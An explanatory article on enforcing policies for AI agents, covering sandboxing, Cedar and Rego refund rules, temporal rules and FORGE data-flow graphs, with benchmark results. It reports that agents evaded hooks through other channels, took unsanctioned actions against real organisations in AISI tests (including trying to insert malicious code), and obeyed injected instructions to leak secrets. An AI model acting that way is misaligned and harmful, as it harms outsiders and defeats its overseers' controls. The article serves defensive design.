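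At first, Microsoft ran the agent's code on the same machine as the agent's credentials and the program that controlled it. A hook could inspect a command before it ran, but the agent could also read, change or stop the hook. Microsoft therefore moved the model-written code into a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel and kept the controlling program outside. The virtual machine can connect only to approved addresses, so if the agent tries to upload an image to an unapproved website, the upload fails.

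A list of approved addresses can't prevent every theft, because the agent needs access to GitHub and a thief could send a stolen token there too. Tools inside the virtual machine therefore never hold a real credential. They receive a placeholder, which a proxy at the boundary exchanges for a short-lived credential as the request leaves. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. A standing credential would still work in the agent's next task, or for anyone who copied it.

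Permissions in the cloud account set a further limit. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* explains that an administrator can lend the agent temporary permissions, but the action still fails if the administrator's own permissions don't cover it. The error message includes the administrator's name, which makes this failure unusually easy to trace.

These measures would have stopped the image upload and the self-issued tokens. They would not have stopped the agent from shutting down the virtual machine, because it was authorized to do so and judged badly. Microsoft is building a separate guard that scores an action by what it does, what it affects and how good the evidence for it is. For now, a person must approve every change and the system blocks deletions. Microsoft presents its design as a way to rely less on human review, but it still relies entirely on human review for changes to production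 systems. It gives no incident rates from before and after the redesign, so its account explains the reasons for the new design better than it shows the benefit.

Microsoft reports a recently closed gap that also applies to simpler agents. When the system blocked an action through one tool, the agent could still perform it through another channel that skipped the hooks.

### A sandbox that held

An agent can also do damage without bypassing any control. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave agents a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source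 project, but a human maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence that the actions caused real-world harm.

The agents reached the internet without escaping their sandbox, because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. The sandbox protected AISI's other systems, as intended, but left the rest of the internet within reach. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, calls this an authority failure, meaning that the agent could do more than anyone had authorised.

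The agents had no specific instruction to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt made the challenge appear to have no solution within its scope. But AISI also saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the task properly. AISI now requires a justification for internet access and is adding finer network controls, which it already used in all its other evaluations.

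A list of permitted websites might not have been enough, because sites that host software for download often accept contributions too. The control would have to let the agent read from such a site but not post to it. AISI also had no monitoring dedicated to watching the evaluation live, and its general security monitoring flagged unusual outgoing data only on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.

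### Placing the retailer's rules

The retailer's agent runs no code and has only three tools, so it needs much simpler enforcement than Azure SRE Agent. Most of its refund rules belong in the refund tool, which can read the order, payment, delivery and confirmation records those rules depend on. Staff refunds go through the same checks.

Only the agent needs staff approval for refunds above $100. The refund tool can still enforce this rule, provided the agent has its own identity and doesn't share a login with staff. The tool will then hold the $120 refund for the grinder until it finds an approval for that order and amount.

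The best way to restrict where an agent sends email is to leave the recipient's address out of the email tool's arguments. The tool can instead accept an order number and look up the address itself. The agent could still include one customer's details in an email to another, so the order lookup tool should return only the verified customer's orders.

The agent's final reply doesn't pass through any of these tools, so the retailer needs a hook on the reply itself. The hook can insert a fixed refund notice when a refund has gone through, and pass other replies to a model-based guardrail that checks for promises the retailer never made. The guardrail is the weakest of the retailer's checks because it depends on a model's judgment.

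The sandbox needs one main rule, which lets the agent's process connect only to the model provider and the three tools. The agent then can't reach the payment company's website, even if somebody later gives it a browser. The refund tool holds the payment credential, which is limited to refunds if the payment company offers that option. An attacker who took over the agent's process would find a token for requesting refunds, but nothing that would let them pay themselves directly.

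### Central control and rules in each tool

AWS and Microsoft argue against this kind of arrangement as companies grow. AWS accepts that checks in tools are more robust than prompts, but says they become hard to audit when they are spread over many services. Microsoft reports that its customers were patching together classifiers and custom checks throughout their code. The argument is convincing for a bank with hundreds of tools and several frameworks, because with central enforcement its security team could change a limit once and look for refusals in one log.

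Both companies have a commercial interest in where the rules are enforced. Amazon sells the gateway. Microsoft's interest is less direct, because it gives ACS away and its toolkit runs without Microsoft's cloud, but it sells services for building agents, and the ACS website carries endorsements from companies that sell monitoring and security for them. Aviatrix, which sells network firewalls, argues that only the network can guarantee enforcement. None of the three offers a measurement of whether central rules prevent more mistakes than rules in tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* also promises to remove the need for custom security code, but in the refund example somebody still has to write the code that looks up the order.

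Central control is risky because one wrong rule affects every agent, and a gateway that fails closed during an outage stops them all. The retailer can get much of the benefit without a gateway by keeping its rules in one shared repository and running a copy of the policy engine inside each tool. An auditor can then read all the rules together, and a fault in one tool leaves the others working. But someone has to make sure that every tool loads the current rules and runs the check. That might take an afternoon with three tools, but nobody would keep it up for long with three hundred, so a gateway would be the better choice at that scale.

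## Writing rules for a single tool call

The retailer has agreed its refund rules in English and now has to write them in a language that a policy engine can evaluate. In a simple example, the agent may issue refunds under $500, and nobody may refund an order more than 90 days old. These figures come from AWS and are looser than the limits the retailer's managers chose, but most of the managers' rules have the same form.

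### A refund policy in Cedar

In Cedar, Amazon's language for permissions, the two rules might look like this:

```
// Policy 1: refunds under $500
permit (
  principal is Customer,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource is Order
)
when { context.amount < 500 };

// Policy 2: no refunds on orders over 90 days old
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"issueRefund",
  resource
)
when { resource.ordered.offset(duration("90d")) < context.now };
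```

Each policy begins with its effect, either `permit` or `forbid`. The scope, in parentheses, specifies who is acting (the principal), what they want to do (the action) and to what (the resource). Policy 1 covers any customer and any order. In Policy 2, the bare words `principal` and `resource` set no limit, so the ban covers everyone.

Conditions come last in a policy. The policy applies only if its `when` clause is true and its `unless` clause, if it has one, is false. The `when` clause in Policy 2 adds 90 days to the order date and is true if the result is in the past. Adding `unless { resource.recalled }` would exempt products the manufacturer has recalled.

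When the agent calls the refund tool, code in the tool sends Cedar a request with four parts. For the broken coffee grinder, the principal is customer C77, the action is `issueRefund`, the resource is order A1001, and the context holds the $120 amount and the current time. The code also gives Cedar the order's stored details, including its date.

Cedar checks the request against the policies. If any `forbid` policy applies, Cedar denies the request. If no `forbid` policy applies and at least one `permit` policy does, Cedar allows it. If no policy applies, Cedar denies the request, which is called default deny.

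The order of the policies doesn't affect the decision, because evaluating one policy can't change the data another reads. In many firewalls, by contrast, the first matching rule applies, so moving a rule can let through traffic that should be blocked. *Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) models the language in Lean and proves properties such as order independence.

Since `forbid` always overrides `permit`, a company can stop an agent without changing its other rules. AWS's *Common policy patterns* includes an emergency shutdown with a single rule, `forbid (principal, action, resource);`, which blocks every tool call until someone removes it.

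### Three refunds

| Request | Policy 1 (permit) | Policy 2 (forbid) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 on a 30-day-old order | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| $120 on a 120-day-old order | Applies | Applies | Deny |
| $500 on a 10-day-old order | Does not apply | Does not apply | Deny by default |

The first refund is under $500, and the order has 60 days left before the ban begins. The second is also under $500, but the ban began 30 days ago and overrides the permission. The third is exactly $500, so no policy permits it, and it is denied even though no policy forbids it.

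A manager who said "up to $500" would not expect that third result. AWS says its version of the rule always denies refunds over $500, which is true but doesn't mention a refund of exactly $500. If the managers want to allow refunds of exactly $500, the rule needs `<=` instead of `<`. They also have to decide how to handle cents, because Cedar has no floating-point numbers. The retailer can count in cents or use Cedar's decimal type, which allows four decimal places.

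The two refusals also give the refund tool different information, because Cedar returns the policies that determined each decision. For the 120-day-old order, it returns Policy 2, so the tool can tell the agent that the order is too old. For the $500 refund, it returns an empty list, so the tool has no reason to pass on. The retailer could provide one by adding a policy that forbids refunds of $500 or more, but that policy would also override any later policy that let senior staff refund larger sums.

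### When a fact is missing

Suppose the retailer imported some orders from an older system without their dates. For these orders, the missing date causes an error in Policy 2's condition, so Cedar skips the policy. Policy 1 still applies, so a $120 refund goes through no matter how old the order is.

Cedar's documentation defends skipping policies that produce errors. If any error led to a refusal, an application that worked well with 100 policies might start refusing everything because of a mistake in the 101st. That is a good argument for a photo-sharing site, where a total outage is worse than one wrong decision, but a weaker one for refunds, because customers can wait while someone fixes the rule. Skipping was still the only mode in version 4.11.0 of Cedar's core library, but Cedar reports errors alongside its decision, so the refund tool can refuse whenever Cedar reports one.

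The retailer can also prevent most of these errors before launch. Cedar's validator compares policies with a schema, which lists the fields in each kind of record. If the schema marks the order date as optional, the validator rejects Policy 2 until the author adds a check that the date exists. The author then has to decide what should happen when the date is missing.

Another protection is to repeat the age limit inside Policy 1, so that it permits only refunds under $500 on orders no more than 90 days old. A missing date then causes an error in the permission itself, so Cedar refuses the refund by default. The separate ban is still worth keeping, because someone may later write a new permission for loyal customers and forget the age limit.

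### The same policy in Rego

Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent, can express the same two rules:

```
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.amount < 500
  not too_old
}

too_old if input.order.age_days > 90
```

Here `input` is the JSON document that the refund tool sends, with the order's age already calculated. Every line inside the braces must be true for `allow` to be true. If the policy has a second `allow` rule, a refund needs to satisfy only one of them.

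Rego attaches no special meaning to the name `allow`, so the refund tool has to request its value and act on it. The policy's author creates default deny with the line `default allow := false`. Styra's *Rego Keyword* explains that without such a line the result can be undefined instead of false, and the calling program has to handle that case.

Missing data is also dangerous here, because a Rego condition on a missing field does not hold. If the tool omits `age_days`, `not too_old` is true and Rego allows the refund without reporting an error. Writing `input.order.age_days <= 90` inside `allow` is safer, because a missing value then prevents approval.

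Teleport's *Security Benchmarking Authorization Policy Engines* lists 27 tests, one of which checks whether an engine still enforces a deny rule when a runtime error occurs. Rego fails this test, and Cedar is predicted to fail it. Teleport calls Rego "expressive but error-prone" and Cedar safe but less flexible. Teleport, which has its own engine in the comparison, advises against using the results to rank engines.

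Rego's main advantage is that it can search lists, add up values and return structured data as well as yes or no. This suits Microsoft's Agent Control Specification, where a rule may need to escalate a call or return a redacted version of it. A company that already uses Rego for its servers also has staff who can read it.

Cedar gives up some of that freedom for safety. It has no general loops, so every evaluation finishes, and default deny is built in, so policy writers can't forget it. Its restrictions also let a program analyse a set of policies mathematically before deployment.

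Cedar is also faster than Rego, but this hardly matters for agents because both take negligible time compared with a language model choosing a tool call. In tests by Cutler and colleagues, many of them at Amazon, Cedar was 43 to 81 times faster on three example applications. In one application, with 50 each of users, groups, documents and folders, a typical decision took 5 microseconds in Cedar and 676 in Rego. All three applications depend on nested groups, which Cedar handles directly and Rego does not.

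Cedar is probably the better choice for the retailer. The retailer's refund rules need only a yes or a no, and the people writing them are more likely to forget to set a default than to need a loop.

### Facts the model can alter

The refund tool took the order date from the retailer's own records. AWS's version of the 90-day rule instead uses `context.input.orderDate`, a tool-call argument supplied by the model. If a customer claims to have bought the grinder last week and the model copies that date into the call, the rule will allow a refund on a 120-day-old order. The model can also get the date wrong by itself, without any attack.

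AWS's *Policy Overview* shows where each part of a request at Amazon's gateway comes from. In its example, a user's login token contains the ID `user-123`, the username `refund-agent` and the role `admin`. The model's call names the refund tool, order 12345 and an amount of $450. The gateway takes the principal from the token and attaches the token's other details to the principal as tags. It takes the action from the tool's name and puts the order number and amount into `context.input`.

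A rule can therefore combine facts that are not equally trustworthy. The login service signs the token and the gateway can detect any change to it, so neither the model nor text hidden in a delivery note can change a customer's role to administrator. The values in `context.input` are less trustworthy because the model writes all of them.

A token identifies only the account that logged in. If the retailer's agent used a single `refund-agent` account for all its work, a rule could confirm that the refund agent made the call but not which customer it was serving. For a rule to check that an order belongs to the customer, the retailer has to pass along the token from that customer's own login.

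The tool can safely take some arguments from the model. It pays exactly the amount the rule checked, so a model that understates the amount only causes a smaller refund. The order number is also fairly safe, because the tool uses it to look up a real record. But that record may belong to someone else, and Policy 1 as written would let any customer claim a refund on any order. Adding `resource.owner == principal` to the policy's conditions fixes this.

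The order date is different because the tool only checks it. A false date changes the decision without changing the payment. The retailer should therefore look up any fact used only for checking, and let the model supply only the values the tool acts on.

This is easy inside the refund tool but takes more work at the gateway. According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the gateway generates its schema from the tools' descriptions, and policy authors can't add their own record types. The retailer's interceptor would therefore have to replace the model's date with the one in the order record.

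### What enforcement changed on three benchmarks

In their third study, Hong and colleagues tested how such checks affect running agents. They measured both rule violations and completed tasks, because some researchers worry that strict rules prevent agents from finishing legitimate work. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, which newer models have since replaced, on the three benchmarks whose requirements they had already classified.

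The airline part of τ²-bench has 50 tasks, and in some the customer tries to get around the rules, for example by requesting a refund on a non-refundable flight. The researchers also took 100 tasks from CAR-bench, the test of a voice assistant for cars, and all 300 from MedAgentBench, the test of a medical-records assistant. None of the medical tasks gives the agent a reason to break a rule, so the researchers added 50 in which the user tries to persuade it to. Another language model played the user throughout.

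Every agent had the full written policy in its prompt. In one condition, nothing enforced the policy, while in the other, checks around the tools blocked any call that broke an enforceable rule. The checks covered all the enforceable requirements in the first two benchmarks and 23 of the 34 in the medical one.

The medical benchmark had a third condition. In its original design, the agent has two generic tools, GET and POST, and writes its own web requests to read or change records. The researchers replaced these with eight typed tools, one for each kind of request, with named arguments. They ran the typed tools with and without checks.

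To count violations in the conditions without enforcement, the researchers ran the same checks but only recorded the results. Some checks needed an argument that the original tool lacked, such as the ID of the user who wants to cancel a ticket. For these, they paused the run, went back to just before the call, asked the model to make it again with the extra argument, and then resumed the original run. If the model couldn't supply the argument, they counted the run as a violation, which may slightly overstate the rates. If it kept making a different call, they marked the run as unknown.

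| Benchmark and model | Condition | Runs with a violation | Unknown | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, GPT-4o | No enforcement | 52% | 0% | 36% |
| | Enforcement | 0% | 0% | 48% |
| τ²-bench, GPT-5 | No enforcement | 20% | 10% | 68% |
| | Enforcement | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | No enforcement | 21% | – | 59% |
| | Enforcement | 0% | – | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | Generic tools, no enforcement | 39% | 9.7% | 64% |
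| | Typed tools, no enforcement | 23% | 0.3% | 59% |
| | Typed tools, enforcement | 0% | 0% | 67% |
| MedAgentBench with manipulative users, GPT-5 | Generic tools, no enforcement | 78% | 4% | – |
| | Typed tools, no enforcement | 62% | 4% | – |
| | Typed tools, enforcement | 0% | 0% | – |

Without enforcement, agents broke at least one rule in 20% to 78% of runs, even though they had been given the rules. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o on the airline tasks, and current models would probably do better still. But the share of GPT-5 runs with a violation rose from 23% to 62% when users tried to manipulate it, so a low rate with honest customers is weak evidence of a low rate with dishonest ones.

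The violation rates are zero by construction when the checks are switched on, because the same checks define a violation and block it. The researchers did not measure these rates, which would be zero even if a rule contained a mistake. The rates also leave out requirements that the checks can't enforce, such as staying neutral or not inventing facts.

Even for the rules it covers, a zero can be misleading. The check meant to stop an agent from cancelling a stranger's ticket compares the ticket's owner with the user ID in the tool call, but the model supplies that ID. An agent that has seen the owner's ID could copy it into the call and pass. The check catches an agent that mixes up two customers, but not a customer who successfully poses as someone else. An ID from a signed token would be much harder to fake.

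CAR-bench provides a more independent measure because it has its own score for following the policy, which is partly based on a language model's judgment. Enforcement raised that score from 0.83 to 0.97, a statistically significant increase.

### Completed tasks

The share of completed tasks rose with enforcement in every comparison, but some of the gains could easily be due to chance. On the airline tasks, GPT-4o completed 24 of 50 with enforcement and 18 without. If enforcement had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 18% of the time. GPT-5 completed 35 with enforcement and 34 without, which is no evidence of a gain.

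The 13-point gain on CAR-bench was significant. The medical gain from adding checks to typed tools, from 59% to 67%, was also significant. The medical gain over the original generic tools, from 64% to 67%, was not significant.

Hong and colleagues looked for an explanation in the run records. When a check blocks a call, the agent receives an error naming the broken requirement and can often try again and finish the task properly. Without the check, the wrong call goes through and the agent may stop there. This explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it, for instance by blocking calls without giving a reason.

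The results are good evidence that enforcement does not seriously reduce the number of completed tasks, and weaker evidence that it increases the number. A single run of one benchmark cost about $80, which limited the number of models and repetitions, and the researchers warn that their tests may detect only large effects. The *LEANGUARD* study, which used smaller models, also found no significant change in completed tasks. Both results depend on rules that fit the tasks. A retailer that wrongly set its refund limit at $50 would block many legitimate refunds, even with a clear error message.

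### Generic web requests and typed tools

Before the researchers enforced any rule, replacing generic web requests with typed tools cut the violation rate from 39% to 23% on the ordinary medical tasks and from 78% to 62% with manipulative users. Typed tools probably help because they fix the address and name the arguments, so the agent has fewer ways to go wrong than when it chooses the address and writes the whole request itself with a generic POST tool.

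Replacing generic tools with typed ones may reduce task completion, which fell from 64% to 59%. Hong and colleagues do not explain the drop or report whether it was significant. Typed tools with checks added reached 67%, so the drop is a reason to add the checks rather than keep the generic tools.

Typed tools also make rules easier to write. Policy 1 can name the action `issueRefund` because the retailer has a tool that only issues refunds. If the agent sent its own requests to the payment company, a refund and a payment to a new recipient could both be calls to the same POST tool. The policy's author would have to tell them apart by their addresses and contents, and anticipate every form a refund request could take.

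### Ten refunds of $490

Policies 1 and 2 both check each call separately. Suppose a customer asks for ten refunds of $490, one after another, each on a recent order. Each refund is under $500, so the agent can issue all ten and the retailer pays out $4,900.

The managers' rule that a refund can't exceed what the customer paid minus earlier refunds would stop repeated claims on one order, because the payment records already contain the running total. It would not stop ten claims on ten different orders, since no single order's record shows the other nine.

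Standard Cedar policies are stateless, meaning they depend only on the current request. AWS now offers a separate language, Dogwood, which accepts every valid Cedar policy and also allows rules that refer to earlier events in a session. However, InfoQ (2026) reports that the engine must then track those events and that policies with these rules lose Cedar's automated analysis.

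## Writing rules that depend on earlier steps

To stop the ten refunds of $490, the retailer needs a rule that keeps a running total. The rule "identify the customer before anything else" also depends on earlier steps, since a refund request that is wrong before an identity check can be acceptable afterwards. Emails are even harder to judge, because a message containing a customer's address is usually harmless but may be a theft if the agent has just read a delivery note with instructions to send addresses to a stranger.

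### Order rules as a state machine

A state machine consists of a few states and the events that move a system from one state to another. Two states are enough to make the retailer's agent identify the customer first:

| State | Order lookup | Refund | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not identified | Allowed. If it confirms who the customer is, the state becomes "identified" | Refused | Refused |
| Identified | Allowed | Allowed if the order belongs to this customer | Allowed |

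The machine also has to record which customer it identified, or one customer could claim a refund on another's order. *Trident* (2026) stores such facts in registers. Its monitor checks each call against the registers before the tool runs and updates them only after the tool succeeds, so a failed lookup doesn't mark a customer as identified.

Developers rarely draw these machines by hand. In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write the permitted order as a regular expression, a notation for patterns in sequences, and a program turns it into a state machine. In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent money last week. The agent must list the transactions first, and can then pay only a sender and an amount that appear in the list.

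Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, leave the states implicit. An AgentSpec rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response to enforce. For the retailer, it might look like this:

```
rule @identify_first
trigger issue_refund
check !customer_identified
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

Here `customer_identified` is a short Python function that takes the agent's history so far and searches it for a successful identity check. Its return value serves the same purpose as the state in the table.

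The response to a broken rule also needs thought. `llm_self_examine` reports the broken rule to the model so it can choose another action, while `stop` ends the whole task. `user_inspection` requires the user's approval to continue. That suits someone supervising their own assistant, but at the retailer the user is the customer, who would be approving their own refund.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that write code, control a robot and drive a car. With the rules on, the robot agent completed no hazardous task in any of ten categories, and its completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule's conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, while a typical coding run took 25 seconds. However, the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, and many of the rules concern a single action, such as pouring water on a laptop.

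*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests rules about the order of tool calls more directly, on the retail and airline tasks of τ-bench. Its retail rule lets the agent open an order only after an earlier call has successfully found the customer by email address, and only if that customer owns the order. With open-weight models, compliance averaged 38% without a guardrail, 82% with AgentSpec and 100% with the paper's own system, Agent-C, which discards a forbidden call and has the model generate another. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C raised compliance from 77% to 100% and task completion from 71.8% to 75.2%.

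Kamath and colleagues argue that AgentSpec does worse because its rules can't refer to stored records, such as a record of who owns an order. That may be right, but the comparison comes from the developers of the better-performing system, and that system's 100% result is measured against the rules it enforces.

All these systems are better at preventing actions than at making them happen. Refusing a call can't make an agent send a confirmation email it has failed to send. Agent-C checks for unfinished duties when the agent tries to end the session, but if any remain, it can only report an error.

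### Running totals

With a register that adds up refunds, the retailer could limit each customer to $1,000 in refunds a day. Two refunds of $490 would go through, and a third would fail. AWS's *Temporal policies* describes how to write such limits in Dogwood, the extension of Cedar, for Amazon's gateway. A rule can count events or add up their values over the past 24 hours at most, or require an earlier event. For example, it can permit a sale of shares only if someone has, within the past hour, approved the sale of the same number of the same shares.

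A rule that limits total spending must count payments still in progress. InfoQ repeats an example from AWS in which an agent requests three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a limit of $5,000. If the rule adds up only completed transfers, it allows all three, because none has completed yet. If it adds up requests, it refuses the third. Agents do make calls in parallel. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) reports that when agents ran on retail tasks, about a fifth of the turns with tool calls contained more than one, although the written policy allowed only one at a time.

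A second weakness is that AWS keeps a separate history for each session, and the calling application decides when a new session begins. If the retailer starts a new session for every chat, a customer can reset the total by opening another chat.

The retailer's daily limit therefore belongs in the payment records. The refund tool can add up the customer's refunds from every chat and reserve the new amount in one database transaction before paying it. The rule then compares the current request with a stored figure, which Cedar can do by itself. An identity check recorded in the customer's session works the same way, so neither rule needs a language that can search the agent's history.

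### Following data through an event graph

A stored total or flag doesn't help with the suspicious email, because the rule depends on what the agent read before writing the email. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE to enforce such rules. FORGE wraps an existing agent without changing how the agent plans, unlike CaMeL, which separates planning from the handling of untrusted data.

FORGE records each message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, with an arrow to every later event that may depend on it. It treats the model as a black box, so it assumes that each output depends on everything in the model's context at the time. The rules are in Datalog, and a simplified set looks like this:

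```
Tainted(x)   :- UntrustedInput(x).
Tainted(x)   :- DependsOn(x, y), Tainted(y).
HasSecret(x) :- SensitiveInput(x).
HasSecret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), HasSecret(y).
Deny(x)      :- ExternalSend(x), Tainted(x), HasSecret(x).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on another tainted event. Because this definition refers to itself, the "tainted" label passes through any number of steps. The "has secret" label spreads in the same way, so if the agent summarises a secret file, translates the summary and pastes it into an email, the email still carries that label. The last line blocks any message to an outsider that carries both labels.

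In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to summarise a document from an outside vendor and email the summary to the user.

| Event | What happens | Tainted | Has secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A system message sets up the agent | No | No |
| 1 | The user asks for the summary | No | No |
| 2 | The agent calls the file tool to read the vendor's document | No | No |
| 3 | The tool returns the document, which contains an instruction to send internal data to an attacker | Yes | No |
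| 4 | The agent calls the file tool to read a confidential file | Yes | No |
| 5 | The tool returns the confidential file | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | The agent tries to email an outside address | Yes | Yes |

FORGE holds the email until the graph contains everything the email depends on, and then evaluates the rules. The email is an external message. It depends on event 3, which makes it tainted, and on event 5, which gives it the secret label. The last rule therefore applies, so the email tool never runs and the agent receives an explanation.

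These rules allow or block an email based on whether the agent has already opened the confidential file, without examining the email's text. They would block even an innocent summary if the agent had opened the file first.

FORGE guarantees that an action the rules deny will never run, provided two conditions hold. One is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through FORGE. It intercepts tool calls from several agent frameworks and web requests made through two common Python libraries, but code can bypass it by opening a raw network connection.

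The other condition is faithful observation, which means the facts given to the rules must be correct. An unnecessary arrow in the graph only causes extra blocking, but a missing arrow can leak a secret. Even when both conditions hold, FORGE allows anything a badly written rule allows.

Faithful observation is especially difficult when a classifier decides what is secret. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta et al., 2026) gives an example in which a classifier rates two messages as 45% and 25% likely to contain proprietary information. With a 50% threshold, neither is labeled secret, yet the chance that at least one contains such information could be as high as 70%. The researchers propose keeping the probabilities and blocking an action when the upper bound on the combined risk is too high. The retailer doesn't need this for order lookups,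 because they always return private data.

### Customer service, where completion rose

Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on all 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, running each task four times with each of three models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. All agents had the written policy in their prompt, and in half the runs FORGE also enforced a Datalog version of it.

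On the airline tasks, the share of successful runs rose from 74.7% to 81.5%. GPT-5.2 gained the most, from 63.0% to 77.5%, while Gemini fell from 82.5% to 81.0%. On the retail tasks, the share rose from 86.3% to 87.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

FORGE blocked 93 calls on the airline tasks, most often cancellations of bookings that didn't qualify or charges for bags nobody had requested. It blocked 153 on the retail tasks, including 24 for the wrong refund destination and 18 for missing authentication.

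The airline gain came from the tasks where FORGE intervened. FORGE blocked at least one call in 33 of the 150 combinations of airline task and model. Success in those 33 rose from 38.6% to 69.7%, while in the other 117 it stayed at 84.8%. This result supports Hong and colleagues' suggestion that agents recover when a refusal explains what was wrong, although it doesn't show how much the explanation contributes.

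The benchmark's scores may understate the benefit because they depend mainly on the final state of the database. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up products before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those runs still received full marks.

The improvement is weaker evidence for data-flow rules, because these policies mostly check records, consent and the order of calls. Some checks are also loose. The airline rule accepts any confirmation in the conversation, even one about a different booking, so a customer who agrees to change seat class also satisfies the consent check for a cancellation.

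Enforcement added little time or cost. With 32 agents running at once, the median check took 0.72 milliseconds, measured from the agent's side. The average airline run went from 67.1 to 70.7 seconds, and its cost rose from 25.7 to 26.6 cents. Retail runs took about as long as before and cost half a cent more.

Two other tests were very small. In one, an outside document contained instructions for an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini to email secret merger plans to an attacker. The agent followed them in all five runs when the only safeguard was a prompt forbidding it, and in none of the five runs under each of three FORGE configurations. It also completed a harmless email task in every run, but an agent with a true success rate of 70% would succeed five times out of five about one time in six. Average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds, and the cost stayed below half a cent.

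The other small test had 15 runs with FORGE and 15 without, on a system of five agents that assesses the side effects of drugs. Without FORGE, the agents queried a US government drug database 40 times without the required approval. FORGE blocked every such attempt, and the answers were correct in all 30 runs. Average time rose from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds and cost from 5.9 to 7.1 cents. However, the refusal message included an instruction to keep requesting approval until it was granted. The test shows that FORGE can enforce the order of two steps, but not that the approval was a meaningful check.

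### Prompt injection, where completion fell by a quarter

AgentDojo is a benchmark of banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads. The researchers ran GPT-4o on it five times, each time with 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs. In the configurations below, the agent saw the user's request again after each batch of tool results, which is itself a simple defence.

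| Added defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% | 5.9 s |
| List of allowed tools, chosen by a model for each task | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% | 6.4 s |
| FORGE with rules on each argument | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% | 7.7 s |
| FORGE with a strict information-flow policy | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% | 10.2 s |

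The researchers did not record API costs.

The strict policy comes from an earlier system called FIDES. Once the agent has read anything untrusted, this policy blocks every call with real consequences, which makes most of the benchmark's tasks impossible.

The researchers' own policy is much more detailed than the one-line rule about emails. After reading untrusted text, the agent may still send something, but only if the user requested that kind of action and the destination comes from the user's request or a trusted record. If the user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE identifies that file from the file list and blocks the deletion of any other. It has to check every list the agent has seen, because after the first deletion, the second-largest file would be the largest in a new list.

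The 0.9% includes some attempts that FORGE blocked. Without them, the rate is 0.2%, or 10 of 4,745 runs. In all ten, the agent recommended an attacker's hotel in its final reply, which involves no tool call for FORGE to check.

Even so, the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by a quarter. The drop seems to depend on whether an agent can fix the problem that caused the refusal. On τ²-bench, the rules and the tasks come from the same written policy, so a correct solution rarely needs a forbidden call. An agent blocked for not getting the customer's consent can ask for it and try again. Agents still succeeded in 76% of the airline runs and 82% of the retail runs in which FORGE had blocked something.

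Refusals on AgentDojo often depend on where a piece of information came from, which retrying can't change. If a user asks an agent to pay an emailed invoice, the account number has to come from the email. Agents completed only 36 of the 151 ordinary runs that included a refusal. The other 115 make up 24% of all ordinary runs, close to the 21-point drop in completed tasks.

The list of allowed tools is a strong alternative to FORGE's argument rules, which prevented another 2.2 points of attacks but lost another 10.9 points of ordinary tasks. That trade-off could be worthwhile for an agent that makes bank transfers, but probably not for one that sorts meeting notes. GPT-4o is also an old model. A newer model that ignored more injected instructions would gain less from the rules, but they would still block the same legitimate actions.

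### When an event graph is worth building

The one-line email rule would work badly for the retailer because every order lookup returns the customer's private details along with delivery notes that a stranger may have written. Any later email would carry both labels, and since all customers are outsiders, FORGE would block every refund confirmation. The limits already built into the email and lookup tools work better for the retailer. They prevent an injected instruction from redirecting an email or reaching another customer's data, without needing a program to track what the agent has read.

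Most of a company's rules probably don't need the graph, since Hong and colleagues found that only five of 93 enforceable requirements concerned order or data flow. The graph becomes useful when an agent must choose recipients freely and handle both secrets and untrusted text in one session.

The graph can also help when several agents work on the same material. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to stop a coding agent from publishing code until every edit had passed a security scan. In their demonstration, the agent wrote a search function that passed its tests but was open to SQL injection. FORGE blocked publication, then allowed it after the agent ran the scanner and fixed the flaw. For a single agent, a state machine that returned to "not scanned" after each edit would work nearly as well. When several agents edit at once, the graph can show which edits each scan covered.

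More precise tracking can reduce wrongly blocked actions. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) labels each file separately, as well as the agent's context. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites it with a confidential server list and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because copying the list also copied its label. The agent's context doesn't get the confidential label, since the agent never read the list.

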